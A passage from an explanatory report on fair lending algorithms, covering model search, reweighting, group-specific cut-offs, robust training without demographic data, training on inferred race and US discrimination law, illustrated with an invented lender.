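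On new data, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18 audits, but both error rates stayed at or below those of the current model in only two. In one audit of the German data, the alternative model approved 62 per cent of the people who would default, compared with 34 per cent for the current model. Such a model fits the audit set too closely, and no lender would regard it as an equal substitute.

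### When to stop searching

Some lenders worry that a duty to search would never end. Hays and colleagues offer a stopping rule. After training t models, the developers can calculate a limit on the chance that the next one will beat the best so far:

p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

where δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. Multiplying p by the smallest gap so far gives a limit on the average improvement to expect from one more model. With a best gap of 5 points and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.37 points after 100 models and 0.05 points after 1,000. The lender stops when the limit falls below whatever improvement it considers worth the cost of another model.

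In the experiments, the true gain from training another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and the rule usually stopped tens of models later than necessary. Hays and colleagues trained on only 3,000 records at a time, and they expect models trained on larger datasets to vary less. The guarantee assumes that developers train each model independently by the same procedure. The two-team arrangement makes this easier to ensure, because developers who receive no scores during the search cannot adjust later models in response to them.

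A lender cannot use this rule to find out whether other inputs or another type of model would do better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) therefore proposes searching across types of model as well as within one, with mortgage lending as its example. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether any better alternative exists. The test starts by assuming that none exists, so a lender with little data would usually pass even if a better alternative did exist.

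A search that uses group data only at the end can also miss most of the possible improvement. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, compared random searches with a method that uses the groups directly. On the German data, the best of 40 random models could cut the statistical parity gap by 46 per cent with a loss of 2 points of accuracy. The direct method removed the whole gap and lost less than half a point.

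### How training weights expose the groups

A lender can aim for a smaller gap from the start by steering the training. The best-known general method comes from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* by Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018). It turns the task into a series of ordinary training runs:

1. An ordinary algorithm trains a model.
2. Someone who knows the groups measures the gap and raises its "price", λ, if it is too wide.
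3. That person uses λ to calculate a weight for each training record.
4. The algorithm trains again with the new weights, and the process repeats.

Suppose the invented lender wants to minimise the share of wrong decisions plus λ times the statistical parity gap. Each wrong decision counts as 1. Approving someone in group A widens the gap, which adds λ × 1,000/800 = 1.25λ to the cost. Approving someone in group B narrows it, which subtracts λ × 1,000/200 = 5λ. With λ = 0.1, the weights are:

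| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 − 1.25λ = 0.875 | 1 + 1.25λ = 1.125 |
| Group B | 1 + 5λ = 1.5 | 1 − 5λ = 0.5 |

The algorithm now treats a wrongful refusal in group B as much more serious than one in group A. But the developers already know who repaid in the training data, so when they see a weight of 1.5 next to a repaid loan, they know the borrower is in group B. A single round of weights reveals everyone's group. One response in Blattner and colleagues' study was to retrain with new weights for the records, which could leak groups in the same way.

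The finished model can make decisions without using anyone's group as an input. But the standard version of the method keeps the models from many rounds and picks one at random for each decision. Gillis and colleagues object that a refused applicant could keep reapplying until approved. A lender can instead use a single model from the set, but may lose part of the method's guarantee.

Hays and colleagues retrained models with Fairlearn, an open-source package that includes the reductions method. The gaps were smaller overall but still varied substantially from one model to the next, so a lender could steer the training of many models this way and let the compliance team choose among them.

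### Keeping the weights from the developers

The simplest fix is to have the compliance team train the model. The developers supply their code and chosen inputs, the compliance team runs the method with the group labels, and only the finished model goes back. This reveals roughly as much about the group labels as one fairness score would. But the compliance team then needs engineers, and it must review a model it built. The developers may also struggle to explain or repair a model whose training they could not watch.

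If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the compliance team can leave the training to the developers and send them the difference between the groups' averages for each input. The developers can then calculate the gap in average scores for any choice of weights by multiplying each difference by its input's weight and adding the results. They also learn which inputs distinguish the groups, which helps them guess an applicant's group. Exact averages can expose individuals much as exact fairness scores can, so the compliance team should add noise. This method does not work for decision trees, and it controls average scores rather than approval rates.

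*A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lets developers work with a wider range of models. The developers generate many random scoring rules and send the scores to a third party that holds the group data. The third party approves the rules whose scores are nearly unrelated to group membership, and the developers combine those rules into a model. If the gap between groups' average scores is at most 2 points for every approved rule, it is also at most 2 points for any average of those rules, but it may be larger for a combination with large or negative weights.

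The developers never receive any individual's weight or label, but each verdict still gives them a yes-or-no answer about the groups. At the invented lender, 2,000 verdicts would be well above the minimum of about 717 needed to identify everyone. This scheme therefore needs the same protection as fairness queries, either noise or a limit on the number of rules.

The compliance team can also give the developers a list of randomly altered labels, like the one described earlier for answering fairness queries. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, adapt fair training methods to such labels. With the same 27 per cent chance of swapping each label, the invented lender's list would on average look like this:

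| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 639 | 375 | 58.7% |
| Labelled B | 361 | 195 | 53.9% |

The gap appears to be 4.8 points instead of 15, because each labelled group now contains many people from the other group. To keep the true gap below 5 points, the developers would have to keep the apparent gap below about 1.6 points.

Estimates of the true gap from such a list are typically off by about 6 points with 1,000 records, but only 0.6 with 100,000. The bigger drawback is that the list gives the developers information about applicants' groups. About 40 per cent of the people labelled B really are in group B, twice the share among all applicants. A lender that wants its developers to know nothing about anyone's group could not accept this.

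*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019), by Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, instead adds noise during the reductions method. The compliance team would keep the true labels, run the training and add noise to the calculations in each round, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's group. More rounds require more noise, which makes the model less accurate or the gap harder to control. Encrypted training avoids that noise but is slow.

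### Separate cut-offs

A lender can also keep the model unchanged and change how it uses the scores. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose a cut-off for each group that closes the equal opportunity gap. The compliance team needs only the scores, groups and outcomes to calculate the cut-offs.

Suppose 12 of the 20 highest-scoring refused applicants in group B would repay. If the invented lender lowers group B's cut-off to approve all 20, then 90 of the 120 people in group B who would repay get loans, which is 75 per cent, the same as in group A. The equal opportunity gap disappears and the statistical parity gap falls from 15 points to 5. Under the three-to-one rule, the lender gains 12 units from the 12 good loans and loses 24 on the 8 bad ones, so its profit falls by about 4 per cent.

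Removing the rest of the statistical parity gap means approving ten more people. If half of them would repay, profit falls by about 8 per cent in total, and people in group B who would repay become more likely to be approved than those in group A. The difference can be much larger with real data. Using American credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues estimated that a single cut-off would earn 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit. Separate cut-offs would earn 92.8 per cent if they equalised opportunity between races and 69.8 per cent if they equalised approval rates.

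Although the cut-offs themselves reveal little about individuals, a decision can reveal a person's group to anyone who also sees their score. If the score lies between the two cut-offs, approval means that the person is in group B and refusal means that they are in group A. The lender also needs a group for every new applicant, and where it has only an estimate, some people will get the wrong cut-off. American lenders are not allowed to set separate cut-offs by race.

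Dai and colleagues show that, for statistical parity, this is nonetheless the most efficient correction if the lender knows everyone's true chance of repaying. Their method changes decisions on borderline applicants in each group, because changing those reduces accuracy the least. Removing the gap reduced accuracy by less than half a point on two datasets and by just over 2 points on the third.

These changes can affect one group more than the other. At the invented lender, one changed decision in group B moves the gap four times as far as one in group A, so an efficient correction will concentrate on group B, the smaller group. In the German data, closing the gap changed the decisions on 11.6 per cent of the women and 3.3 per cent of the men. Equally accurate models chosen at random changed the decisions on 6.2 per cent of the women and 5.1 per cent of the men.

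### Corrections that use only permitted inputs

The compliance team can try to get a similar result without using anyone's group at decision time. Suppose the invented lender lowers the cut-off for everyone in the district, where 60 per cent of applicants are in group B. If the newly approved residents have the same mix, closing the statistical parity gap takes 60 extra loans, 36 to group B and 24 to group A, and brings both groups' approval rates to 63 per cent. Approving people from group B alone would take only 30 extra loans. The district rule needs more loans because living in the district predicts group membership imperfectly. It also deliberately uses a proxy variable, and developers who receive the rule can easily work out what it is for.

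*Multiaccuracy* (2019), by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, corrects a model's mistakes instead. An auditor takes the finished model and trains a second one to predict its errors from the permitted inputs. If the second model finds a pattern, such as scores that are consistently too low for applicants with short credit histories, the auditor adds a correction and repeats the process. Formally, it continues until:

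|average of c(x) × (f(x) − y)| ≤ α

for every function c in a chosen collection. Here f(x) is the score, y is the true outcome, and α is the largest error the auditor will accept. If c(x) is 1 for members of some subgroup and 0 for everyone else, the condition limits the average error in that subgroup. Kim and colleagues found that the process can improve accuracy for a group such as Black women even if the algorithm has no data on race or sex. The developers receive a formula for adjusting scores, which reveals less about individuals than a list of weights.

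This method helps a group whose scores are too low, but making scores more accurate can also widen the gap between groups. The invented lender's district-only model gives group B an average score of 64.8 per cent, although only 60 per cent of the group would repay. If other inputs revealed who was in the group, the correction would lower its scores, and the gap in average scores could grow from 4 points to 10. The compliance team should check whether a group's scores are too high or too low before passing on a correction.

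### Several groups at once

Every method becomes harder to use when the lender has to consider several protected attributes. If it wants to narrow five gaps, and each candidate model has an independent 50% chance of narrowing each one, on average only one candidate in 32 will narrow all five. The compliance team can choose the model whose largest gap is smallest, as Gillis and colleagues' program does, but their experiments compared only two groups at a time.

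The reductions method gives each group its own multiplier, λ, so it can control many gaps in one training run. Small groups then get extreme weights. With λ = 0.1, a repaid loan to someone in a group of 10 among 1,000 applicants would have a weight of 1 + 0.1 × 1,000/10 = 11. A few unusual borrowers could distort the model, and their weights would make them easy to recognise. Adding noise would hide them but make the gap for their group almost impossible to control.

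Separate cut-offs have a similar problem. Six racial groups and two sexes make 12 combinations, each with its own cut-off. If one combination has only 20 people who would repay, the approval rate measured among them has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so chance would largely determine that cut-off. Multiaccuracy can check many overlapping subgroups in one process, as long as the permitted inputs identify them and each has enough people in the audit set.

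## What can developers do with no group data, or only a guess at it?

Developers who get no help from the compliance team can still see their model's error for each past borrower. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so the model can predict badly for a small group if this improves its predictions for a large one. Developers can instead use one of several methods for reducing the largest errors, in the hope that the people who benefit will include members of protected groups.

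### Training for the worst-predicted people

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to train models without group data. It addresses services such as speech recognition, where people with a minority accent get worse results and stop using the product. The next version then has less data from them to train on and serves them even worse.

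Let n be the number of people in the training data and α the share of the smallest group that the developers want to protect. In its simplest form, robust training looks for the model with the smallest value of:

max over S of (1/|S|) × (sum of loss over S).

Here S can be any subset of at least αn people, and loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for example the squared difference between the score and the outcome. Finding the worst subset doesn't require group data, because it consists of the αn people with the highest losses. If every protected group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, each group is one of the subsets, so no group's average loss can exceed the worst subset's.

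Suppose the invented lender has two models whose losses depend on the length of an applicant's credit history. Of the 200 applicants with short histories, 120 are in group B and 80 are in group A.

| Average loss | Applicants | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 800 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Short history (the worst fifth) | 200 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Group A | 800 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
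| Group B | 200 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Ordinary training selects model 1 because its average loss is lower. Robust training with α = 0.2 selects model 2 because it predicts the worst fifth better. This helps group B, even though the developers never learn who is in it.

Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother version, in which each person has a weight wᵢ of zero or more. The weights average 1, and the method minimises the largest possible value of:

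(1/n) × sum of wᵢ × lossᵢ, subject to (1/n) × sum of (wᵢ − 1)² ≤ r.

Setting r to (1/α − 1)² is provably enough to protect a smallest group with share α. For α = 0.2, r is 16. Averaging over group B alone means giving its members a weight of 5 and everyone else 0, which uses only 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4 of that 16. The guaranteed upper bound on loss therefore covers group B, but it also covers much more extreme weightings, so it can be far above the group's actual loss. In practice, the algorithm ignores everyone whose loss is below a threshold and minimises the average squared excess above it.

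In a simulation where users left a service in proportion to its errors, the ordinary model's accuracy on the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining in most runs. The robust model's accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent. Hashimoto and colleagues also trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard-American English and had 1,000 crowd workers use them to retype tweets. From the workers' answers, the researchers estimated that robust training would raise median satisfaction among users of African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of those users who stayed from 70 to 85 per cent. Satisfaction among users of Standard-American English fell slightly. The workers were assigned a dialect to type and did not necessarily speak it.

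### Letting a second model look for errors

A person can have a high loss because the model serves people like them badly, or because their record is wrong or their case is a fluke. DRO treats all of these alike. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to separate them by training a second model, the adversary, to predict where the first one fails. The adversary sees each person's permitted inputs x and true outcome y, and produces a number f(x, y) between 0 and 1. This number determines the person's training weight:

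λᵢ = 1 + n × f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / (sum of f over everyone).

The first model and the adversary take turns. The first model adjusts itself to minimise the sum of λᵢ × lossᵢ, and the adversary adjusts its weights to maximise that sum. If the adversary gives a 1 to the 200 applicants with short histories and a 0 to everyone else, their weight is 1 + 1,000/200 = 6 and everyone else's is 1. A simple adversary cannot single out scattered flukes, because they have no inputs in common. Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear adversary.

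They tested adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) on the Adult income data, law school records and COMPAS, a set of American records for predicting reoffending. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the AUC for whichever protected group fared worst.

| Data | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL |
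|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL helped a little on two datasets and did slightly worse than ordinary training on the third. The gain was larger for the smallest group in the Adult data, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that ARL works where the inputs and outcome reveal group membership. A linear model predicted race with 90 per cent accuracy on the Adult data but only 61 per cent on COMPAS. But most people in the Adult data are white, so always guessing "white" would also score well there.

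Wrong outcome records harm both DRO and ARL, because a correct prediction then looks like a mistake. When Lahoti and colleagues reversed some of the outcomes in the Adult data, DRO with α = 0.2 did about as well as ARL until more than a fifth of the outcomes were wrong, and then much worse. ARL's performance also fell. A lender whose files list repaid debts as unpaid could therefore train its model to repeat those errors.

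### Fewer errors, same gap

Both methods help whoever the model predicts badly. Suppose all 200 applicants with short histories were in group A. Switching from model 1 to model 2 would then raise group B's average loss from 0.10 to 0.15 and leave group A's at 0.175. The guarantee would still hold, since 0.15 is below 0.25, but group B, the protected group, would be worse off.

Reducing errors may also leave the gap in approval rates unchanged. The lender's current model makes the wrong decision about 200 of the 800 applicants in group A (25 per cent) and 54 of the 200 in group B (27 per cent). A method based only on errors therefore has almost no gap to correct, although the approval rates are 15 points apart. Lahoti and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to maximise accuracy for the worst-off group, not to equalise outcomes.

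The guarantee can also be uninformative. If loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the lender's 254 mistakes more than fill the worst fifth. DRO can then guarantee only that group B's error rate is no higher than 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that the "least advantaged" group may consist mostly of misclassified cases, with no link to any disadvantaged community.

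Credit poses a further difficulty because nobody can predict repayment exactly. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical on paper and 900 of them will repay. The correct score for each is 90 per cent. With squared loss, that score gives the 100 defaulters a loss of 0.81 each and the others 0.01, so the worst fifth has an average loss of 0.41. A score of 50 per cent gives everyone a loss of 0.25, which is the lowest the worst fifth can have. Robust training on the simplest objective would therefore move the score from the correct 90 per cent to an uninformative 50 per cent. ARL can distort scores in a similar way because its adversary receives the outcomes as input. On the Adult data, it gave high weights even to high earners whom the model had classified correctly. AUC would not reveal this distortion because it depends only on the order of the scores.

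Hashimoto and colleagues say their approach is unsuitable for loan decisions because the minorities it protects may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination. A lender could still use such a method to produce candidate models for the compliance team to test, but has little reason to expect those models to have a smaller gap between groups.

In a newer method, described in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) train one model to sort people into groups and a separate model to make predictions for each group. Each group's error rate should be no higher than it would be under a single shared model or any other group's model. In their experiments, this did better than methods that sorted people by recorded attributes. But the standard is again accuracy, so approval rates can still differ widely between groups even when predictions are accurate for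 all of them. If the learned groups happened to follow race, the lender would also be using different models for different races.

Developers can instead state in advance which differences between people should not matter, an approach Weber and colleagues recommend to banks. For example, if developers decide that applicants with the same household income are alike wherever they live, the training algorithm can search for the postcode changes that increase the loss most and adjust the model to withstand them. In an experiment on the Adult data that Weber and colleagues describe, one such method reduced the largest error-rate gap between the sexes from 21.6 to 8.7 points, while balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners, fell from 82.9 to 78.9 per cent. However, the researchers who ran the experiment had used data on protected attributes to learn which people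 counted as alike. Developers without such data have to rely on their own judgement and may overlook a proxy variable.

### Training on a guess

Developers with names and addresses could estimate people's race and train the model to treat the estimated groups equally. A lender that hides the compliance team's estimates from developers is unlikely to allow this, but other organisations might, or the compliance team could run the training. In either case, the model may still treat the true groups unequally because it was trained on estimates.

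Suppose a model gives every guessed group the same approval rate. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that if a guessed group is as large as the true one, the true group's rate can differ from that common rate by at most γ, the share of the true group's members who have the wrong label.

The invented lender's district shows that this limit can be reached. If the developers guess that its 200 residents are group B and everyone else is group A, 80 of the 200 people in group B have the wrong label, so γ is 40 per cent. For group A it is 80/800, or 10 per cent. The following model approves 57 per cent of both guessed groups:

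| | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In district (guessed B) | 80 of 80 | 34 of 120 | 57% |
| Elsewhere (guessed A) | 456 of 720 | 0 of 80 | 57% |
| Total | 536 of 800 (67%) | 34 of 200 (17%) | 57% |

The gap between the guessed groups is zero, while the true gap is 50 points. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives similar counterexamples for models that predict a number instead of a yes or no.

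Such extreme cases cannot arise if the labels are wrong at random. Equal rates for the guessed groups then imply equal rates for the true groups, provided the labels carry some information. But mistakes in inferred race tend to be related to approvals, as they were in the mortgage data. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) examined voters whose surnames were missing from the standard list and found that the accuracy of ordinary BISG estimates varied strongly with neighbourhood income. A model that had learned patterns in full names gave more accurate estimates at every income level.

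If developers have no names either, they can look for hidden clusters in the inputs and treat those as the groups. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) does this, then removes from the inputs the variation associated with the clusters. It warns that protection for the true groups may be limited if the clusters overlap or are modeled incorrectly. Even clear clusters might separate homeowners from tenants rather than one race from another.

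### Allowing for errors in the guess

Wang, Guo and colleagues propose two ways to protect the true groups. The simpler one requires the model to satisfy the fairness limit for every distribution of people that differs from the guessed group by no more than γ. This can be too strict. Suppose the invented lender wants each group's approval rate to be no more than 5 points below the overall rate. To allow for a 40 per cent error in guessed group B and a 10 per cent error in guessed group A, it would have to approve B at 35 points above the overall rate and A at 5 points above it. The two groups cannot both be above the overall rate, so the lender could meet the limit only by approving everyone or by approving 5 per cent of applicants or fewer.

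The second way also needs a small separate dataset with both true and guessed groups, from which the developers learn how often each kind of mistake occurs. The algorithm then requires the model to satisfy the limit under the worst assignment of people to true groups that fits those frequencies. Kallus and colleagues calculated the range of possible gaps for audits, and this method uses the same range to constrain training.

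Wang, Guo and colleagues tested both robust methods on the Adult data and on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, whom they grouped by education. They randomly assigned between 10 and 50 per cent of people to a wrong group. Models trained on the wrong labels without either method broke the fairness limits for the true groups, and by more as the share of wrong labels grew. Models trained with either method met the limits on average at every level, but they made more prediction errors, especially with the simpler method. With the true labels, the limits had added almost no errors, and the error rate on the Taiwanese data was about 18 per cent with or without them.

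A few recorded labels can help more than treating inaccurate ones cautiously. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) adapted the method from the study of tax audits, in which the true gap lies between the weighted and slope estimates if two covariances have the same sign. During training, they keep the slope estimate below a chosen limit and use a small sample with recorded race to keep the covariances' signs the same. The true gap then also stays below the limit, apart from sampling error.

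They tried this on data from 150,000 Florida voters, predicting who voted in 2016. The algorithm had estimates of race based on names and addresses for everyone in the training data, but the recorded race of only 1,500 people. They set limits of 4, 6, 8 and 10 points on three kinds of gap and checked the results using other voters' recorded race. On average over ten trials, their method met the limit in all 12 cases. Training only on the 1,500 labelled people never met the limit, and neither did the method of Mozannar and colleagues. The approach of Wang, Guo and colleagues met it once, although its software could handle only two of the three gaps. The new method was more accurate than both rivals when it limited the gap in true positive rates, but less accurate when it limited the gap in false positive rates.

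This is the most convincing result for training on inferred race, because the estimates had real errors and the researchers checked the outcome against voters' self-reported race. A card company would first have to obtain those 1,500 records, and applicants who state their race on a form may be harder to find than voters who do.

### Fourteen methods compared

In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) ran 14 methods on four datasets covering health insurance, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission. They reversed the recorded sex of 10 to 90 per cent of people before training, then measured fairness using the true records.

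Four methods did consistently well: a simple reweighting of the training records, the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, Mozannar and colleagues' method for randomly altered labels, and ARL. The two methods of Wang, Guo and colleagues were often inaccurate, and DRO was inaccurate on two datasets. So methods designed for wrong labels had no general advantage over older ones.

ARL's success is weaker evidence than it seems. ARL was stable and fair on the law school and hospital data, but ordinary models were roughly stable and fair there too. On the insurance data its results varied from run to run, and on the employment data it did not equalise the error rates. The ordinary models also used sex as an input and ARL did not, so some of ARL's advantage may have come from leaving sex out, which a lender's developers have already done.

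The fairness measure could hide problems as well. Ghosh and colleagues averaged the difference between the sexes in false positive rates and the difference in true positive rates. If women had a false positive rate 10 points lower than men's and a true positive rate 10 points higher, the score would be a perfect zero. The researchers also reversed labels at random, so their experiment provides little evidence about errors that depend on income or neighbourhood.

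In a more recent test, *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) found that a new method did better than ARL on a set of face photographs. The new method uses other labelled facial features that are correlated with the protected attribute. It is unclear whether it would work on loan files, since the equivalent for a lender would be to deliberately use proxy variables.

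### What the compliance team still has to check

A model trained without group data needs the same tests as any other. The compliance team has to compare groups' approval rates at the cut-off the lender will use. It also has to compare each group's results before and after developers apply a fairness method, because the method can narrow a gap by making predictions worse for the better-treated group. Ghosh and colleagues add that a model may pass at first and become unfair later as applicants change, so the team has to repeat the tests after release.

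The compliance team can also check whom ARL is helping by averaging the training weights for each group. If the 200 applicants with short histories have a weight of 6, the average is 4.0 in group B and 1.5 in group A, so the adversary has found a problem that falls mainly on group B. If all 200 were in group A, the averages would be 1.0 in group B and 2.25 in group A, and the team would know that only group A was getting extra weight. The team should keep these averages to itself, because they would help developers guess who is in group B.

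Models trained on a guess at group membership need a test that does not rely on the same guess. In the district example, a compliance team that inferred group membership from addresses would measure no gap and pass a model with a true gap of 50 points. To detect the gap, the team needs some applicants whose group it knows, for instance from a self-test. With 1,500 such applicants, a fifth of them in group B, the standard error of the measured gap would be about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 50 points easily but too large to tell a gap of 5 from none.

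## Is it lawful to use the hidden attributes to choose or change a model?

Suppose the invented lender replaces its current model with candidate 3, which is just as accurate and cuts the statistical parity gap from 15 points to 5. Approvals in group A fall from 480 to 464, so at least 16 people in that group are denied loans that the current model would have approved. One of them could sue for disparate treatment, arguing that the lender had two equally accurate models and picked the one that approved fewer people of their race.

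No American court seems to have decided this question for a lending model, and the answer probably depends on how the lender used group data. The legal risk is lowest if the compliance team only measures the gap between groups. It is higher if the lender chooses among finished models by their gaps, higher still if it uses group data to train a model, and highest if each decision depends on the applicant's own group.

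### Two Supreme Court cases

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of firefighter promotion exams because white candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. White and Hispanic firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which the city could not justify without a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But the Court left employers free to consider race while designing a test, to give people of every race a fair chance.

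In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not use applicants' race in admissions. One of the majority's reasons was that places are limited, so favoring applicants of one race disadvantages the rest. Likewise, when a lender has a fixed amount to lend, favoring applicants of one race leaves less for the others.

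*Ricci* interprets employment law. The Harvard case interprets the Constitution's equal protection clause, which binds governments, and a statute that applies the same standard to institutions that take federal money. Neither case is about credit, and lenders answer mainly to ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. But judges often borrow reasoning from one discrimination law when they interpret another.

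### Measuring a gap

Measurement alone carries little risk of a disparate-treatment claim. Critics object that it sorts people by race, often by guessing, and prepares the way for decisions based on race, but measuring a gap doesn't change anyone's loan. New Haven compared pass rates by race before it did anything else, and the Court found fault only with what the city did next. Disparate-impact claims also start from such a comparison, and mortgage lenders have to collect the data that makes it possible. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that "you need to test" lending models.

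### Choosing among finished models

A critic can say that in choosing candidate 3 the lender did what New Haven did: it looked at the results by race, disliked them and took the option that changed them. Separating the two teams is no defence here, because it hides race data only from the people who build the candidates, not from the people who pick one.

The lender's best reply is that loan applicants have no claim on a model it has not yet used. New Haven's firefighters, by contrast, had studied for an exam and earned results, which the city then took away. The law professor Pauline Kim reads *Ricci* this way in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). The lender would lose much of this defence if it told 480 people in group A that they had loans and then rescored everyone with candidate 3.

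In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim argues that the first question is whether a particular use of race to reduce bias discriminates against anyone. Kim criticizes other scholars for assuming that any such use discriminates against white people and then looking for a way to justify it as affirmative action. A developer can take race into account in some of the many choices involved in building a model without treating white applicants worse. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which Kim wrote with Emily Black and others, goes further and argues for a duty to search for less discriminatory models. Many equally accurate models usually exist, so a lender cannot fairly call one of them necessary if it never looked for another with a smaller gap between groups. On this view, the current model is just the one the developers happened to train first, so it has no special status as a neutral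 starting point.

Ho and Xiang expect courts to be less sympathetic. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), they predict that judges will treat common fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", which puts the methods at serious risk under the equal protection clause. They look for a safer legal basis for these methods in cases about government contracts, where courts have allowed race-based remedies for an institution's own past discrimination. A private lender would find that basis hard to use because it would have to produce evidence of its own discrimination.

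The answer depends largely on what counts as acting because of race. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court defined a discriminatory purpose as choosing a course at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its harm to a group. The lender can say it chose candidate 3 because of the benefit to group B and in spite of the 16 loans lost in group A. A critic will answer that the lender cannot separate the benefit from the harm, because with 570 loans to give, every extra loan to group B is one fewer for group A.

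The nearest decided case concerns Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. The school board dropped the entrance tests and reserved places for the best students from each middle school, partly to make the intake more diverse. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting. The ruling helps a lender that picks a neutral rule with its racial results in mind. But the appeals court relied partly on the fact that Asian American applicants still had a higher success rate than other groups, even though their share of places had fallen. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case also does not mean that it agrees with the decision.

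If a judge treated the choice as race-based, the lender could try the defence that *Ricci* allows, which is that it had a strong basis in evidence for believing that keeping the old model would be illegal. Since the 2026 amendment of Regulation B, that defence has been weaker for a card company than for a mortgage lender, which can still cite the Fair Housing Act.

The number of candidates may also matter. Picking the better of two models that developers built for ordinary business reasons looks like good management, but generating 10,000 models and keeping the one with the smallest gap is close to training a model on the group data.

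### Training a model with the attribute

The reductions method and others like it use group data to train a model that doesn't take group membership as an input. A plaintiff could argue that this is disparate treatment carried out during training. The lender would reply that two applicants with the same inputs get the same score, whatever their race.

Whether a lender may lawfully use the hidden attributes could depend on why it uses them. Pope and Sydnor's method uses group data to remove the district's proxy effect, so a lender can plausibly say that it used race in training to keep race out of its decisions. A lender would find this harder to say about a method that adjusts the weights until approval rates match. The amended Regulation B's ban on proxies also covers "advantaging" a group, so it could apply to a lender that raises the score of everyone in the district to approve more of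 group B.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley question whether a model trained in this way is neutral. They simulated 2,000 job candidates, about half of them women. The men averaged 11 years of work experience and the women 5, and the women had longer hair. The simulated employer had ignored hair and hired on experience. A candidate with 12 years of experience was almost certain to be hired, while one with 8 years had less than a 1 per cent chance.

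An ordinary model trained on this history hired men at a much higher rate. Lipton and colleagues then applied a published method that uses sex during training to narrow the gap, but produces a model that does not use sex as an input. Women's hiring rate rose to slightly above men's because the new model favoured long hair. Several women with 12 or more years of experience lost jobs they would have had because their hair was short, while several men with too little experience got jobs because their hair was long.

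Hair length had not mattered to the employer. The model used it only because training rewarded identifying women, and hair length was the best available predictor of sex. The model did not receive candidates' sex as an input, so someone checking the inputs for it would find nothing wrong. But the model still favoured candidates whose hair length was typical of women, at the expense of other women.

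A lender is unlikely to use hair length, but an address can work in the same way. Suppose the invented lender closes its 15-point gap by lowering the cut-off in the district and raising it elsewhere, keeping the total at 570 loans. If the people who gain and lose loans have the same mix of groups as their areas, the lender has to move 48 loans. About 19 of the new loans go to group A members in the district, and about 5 of the lost loans would have gone to group B members outside it.

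Lipton and colleagues found a similar effect in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers added artificial discrimination by changing the outcomes of a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. They then trained a model to correct the gap without using sex as an input. The correction was meant to help women, but of the 43 students in the test half of the data who lost their places because of it, 5 were women whose other details resembled those of male applicants.

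*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a longer-term problem with the admissions model. The model favoured applicants in fields that more women had chosen in the past, such as human–computer interaction, over applicants in fields with more men, such as machine learning. This would put a woman who wanted to study machine learning at a disadvantage, and such a policy could reinforce the division it was supposed to correct.

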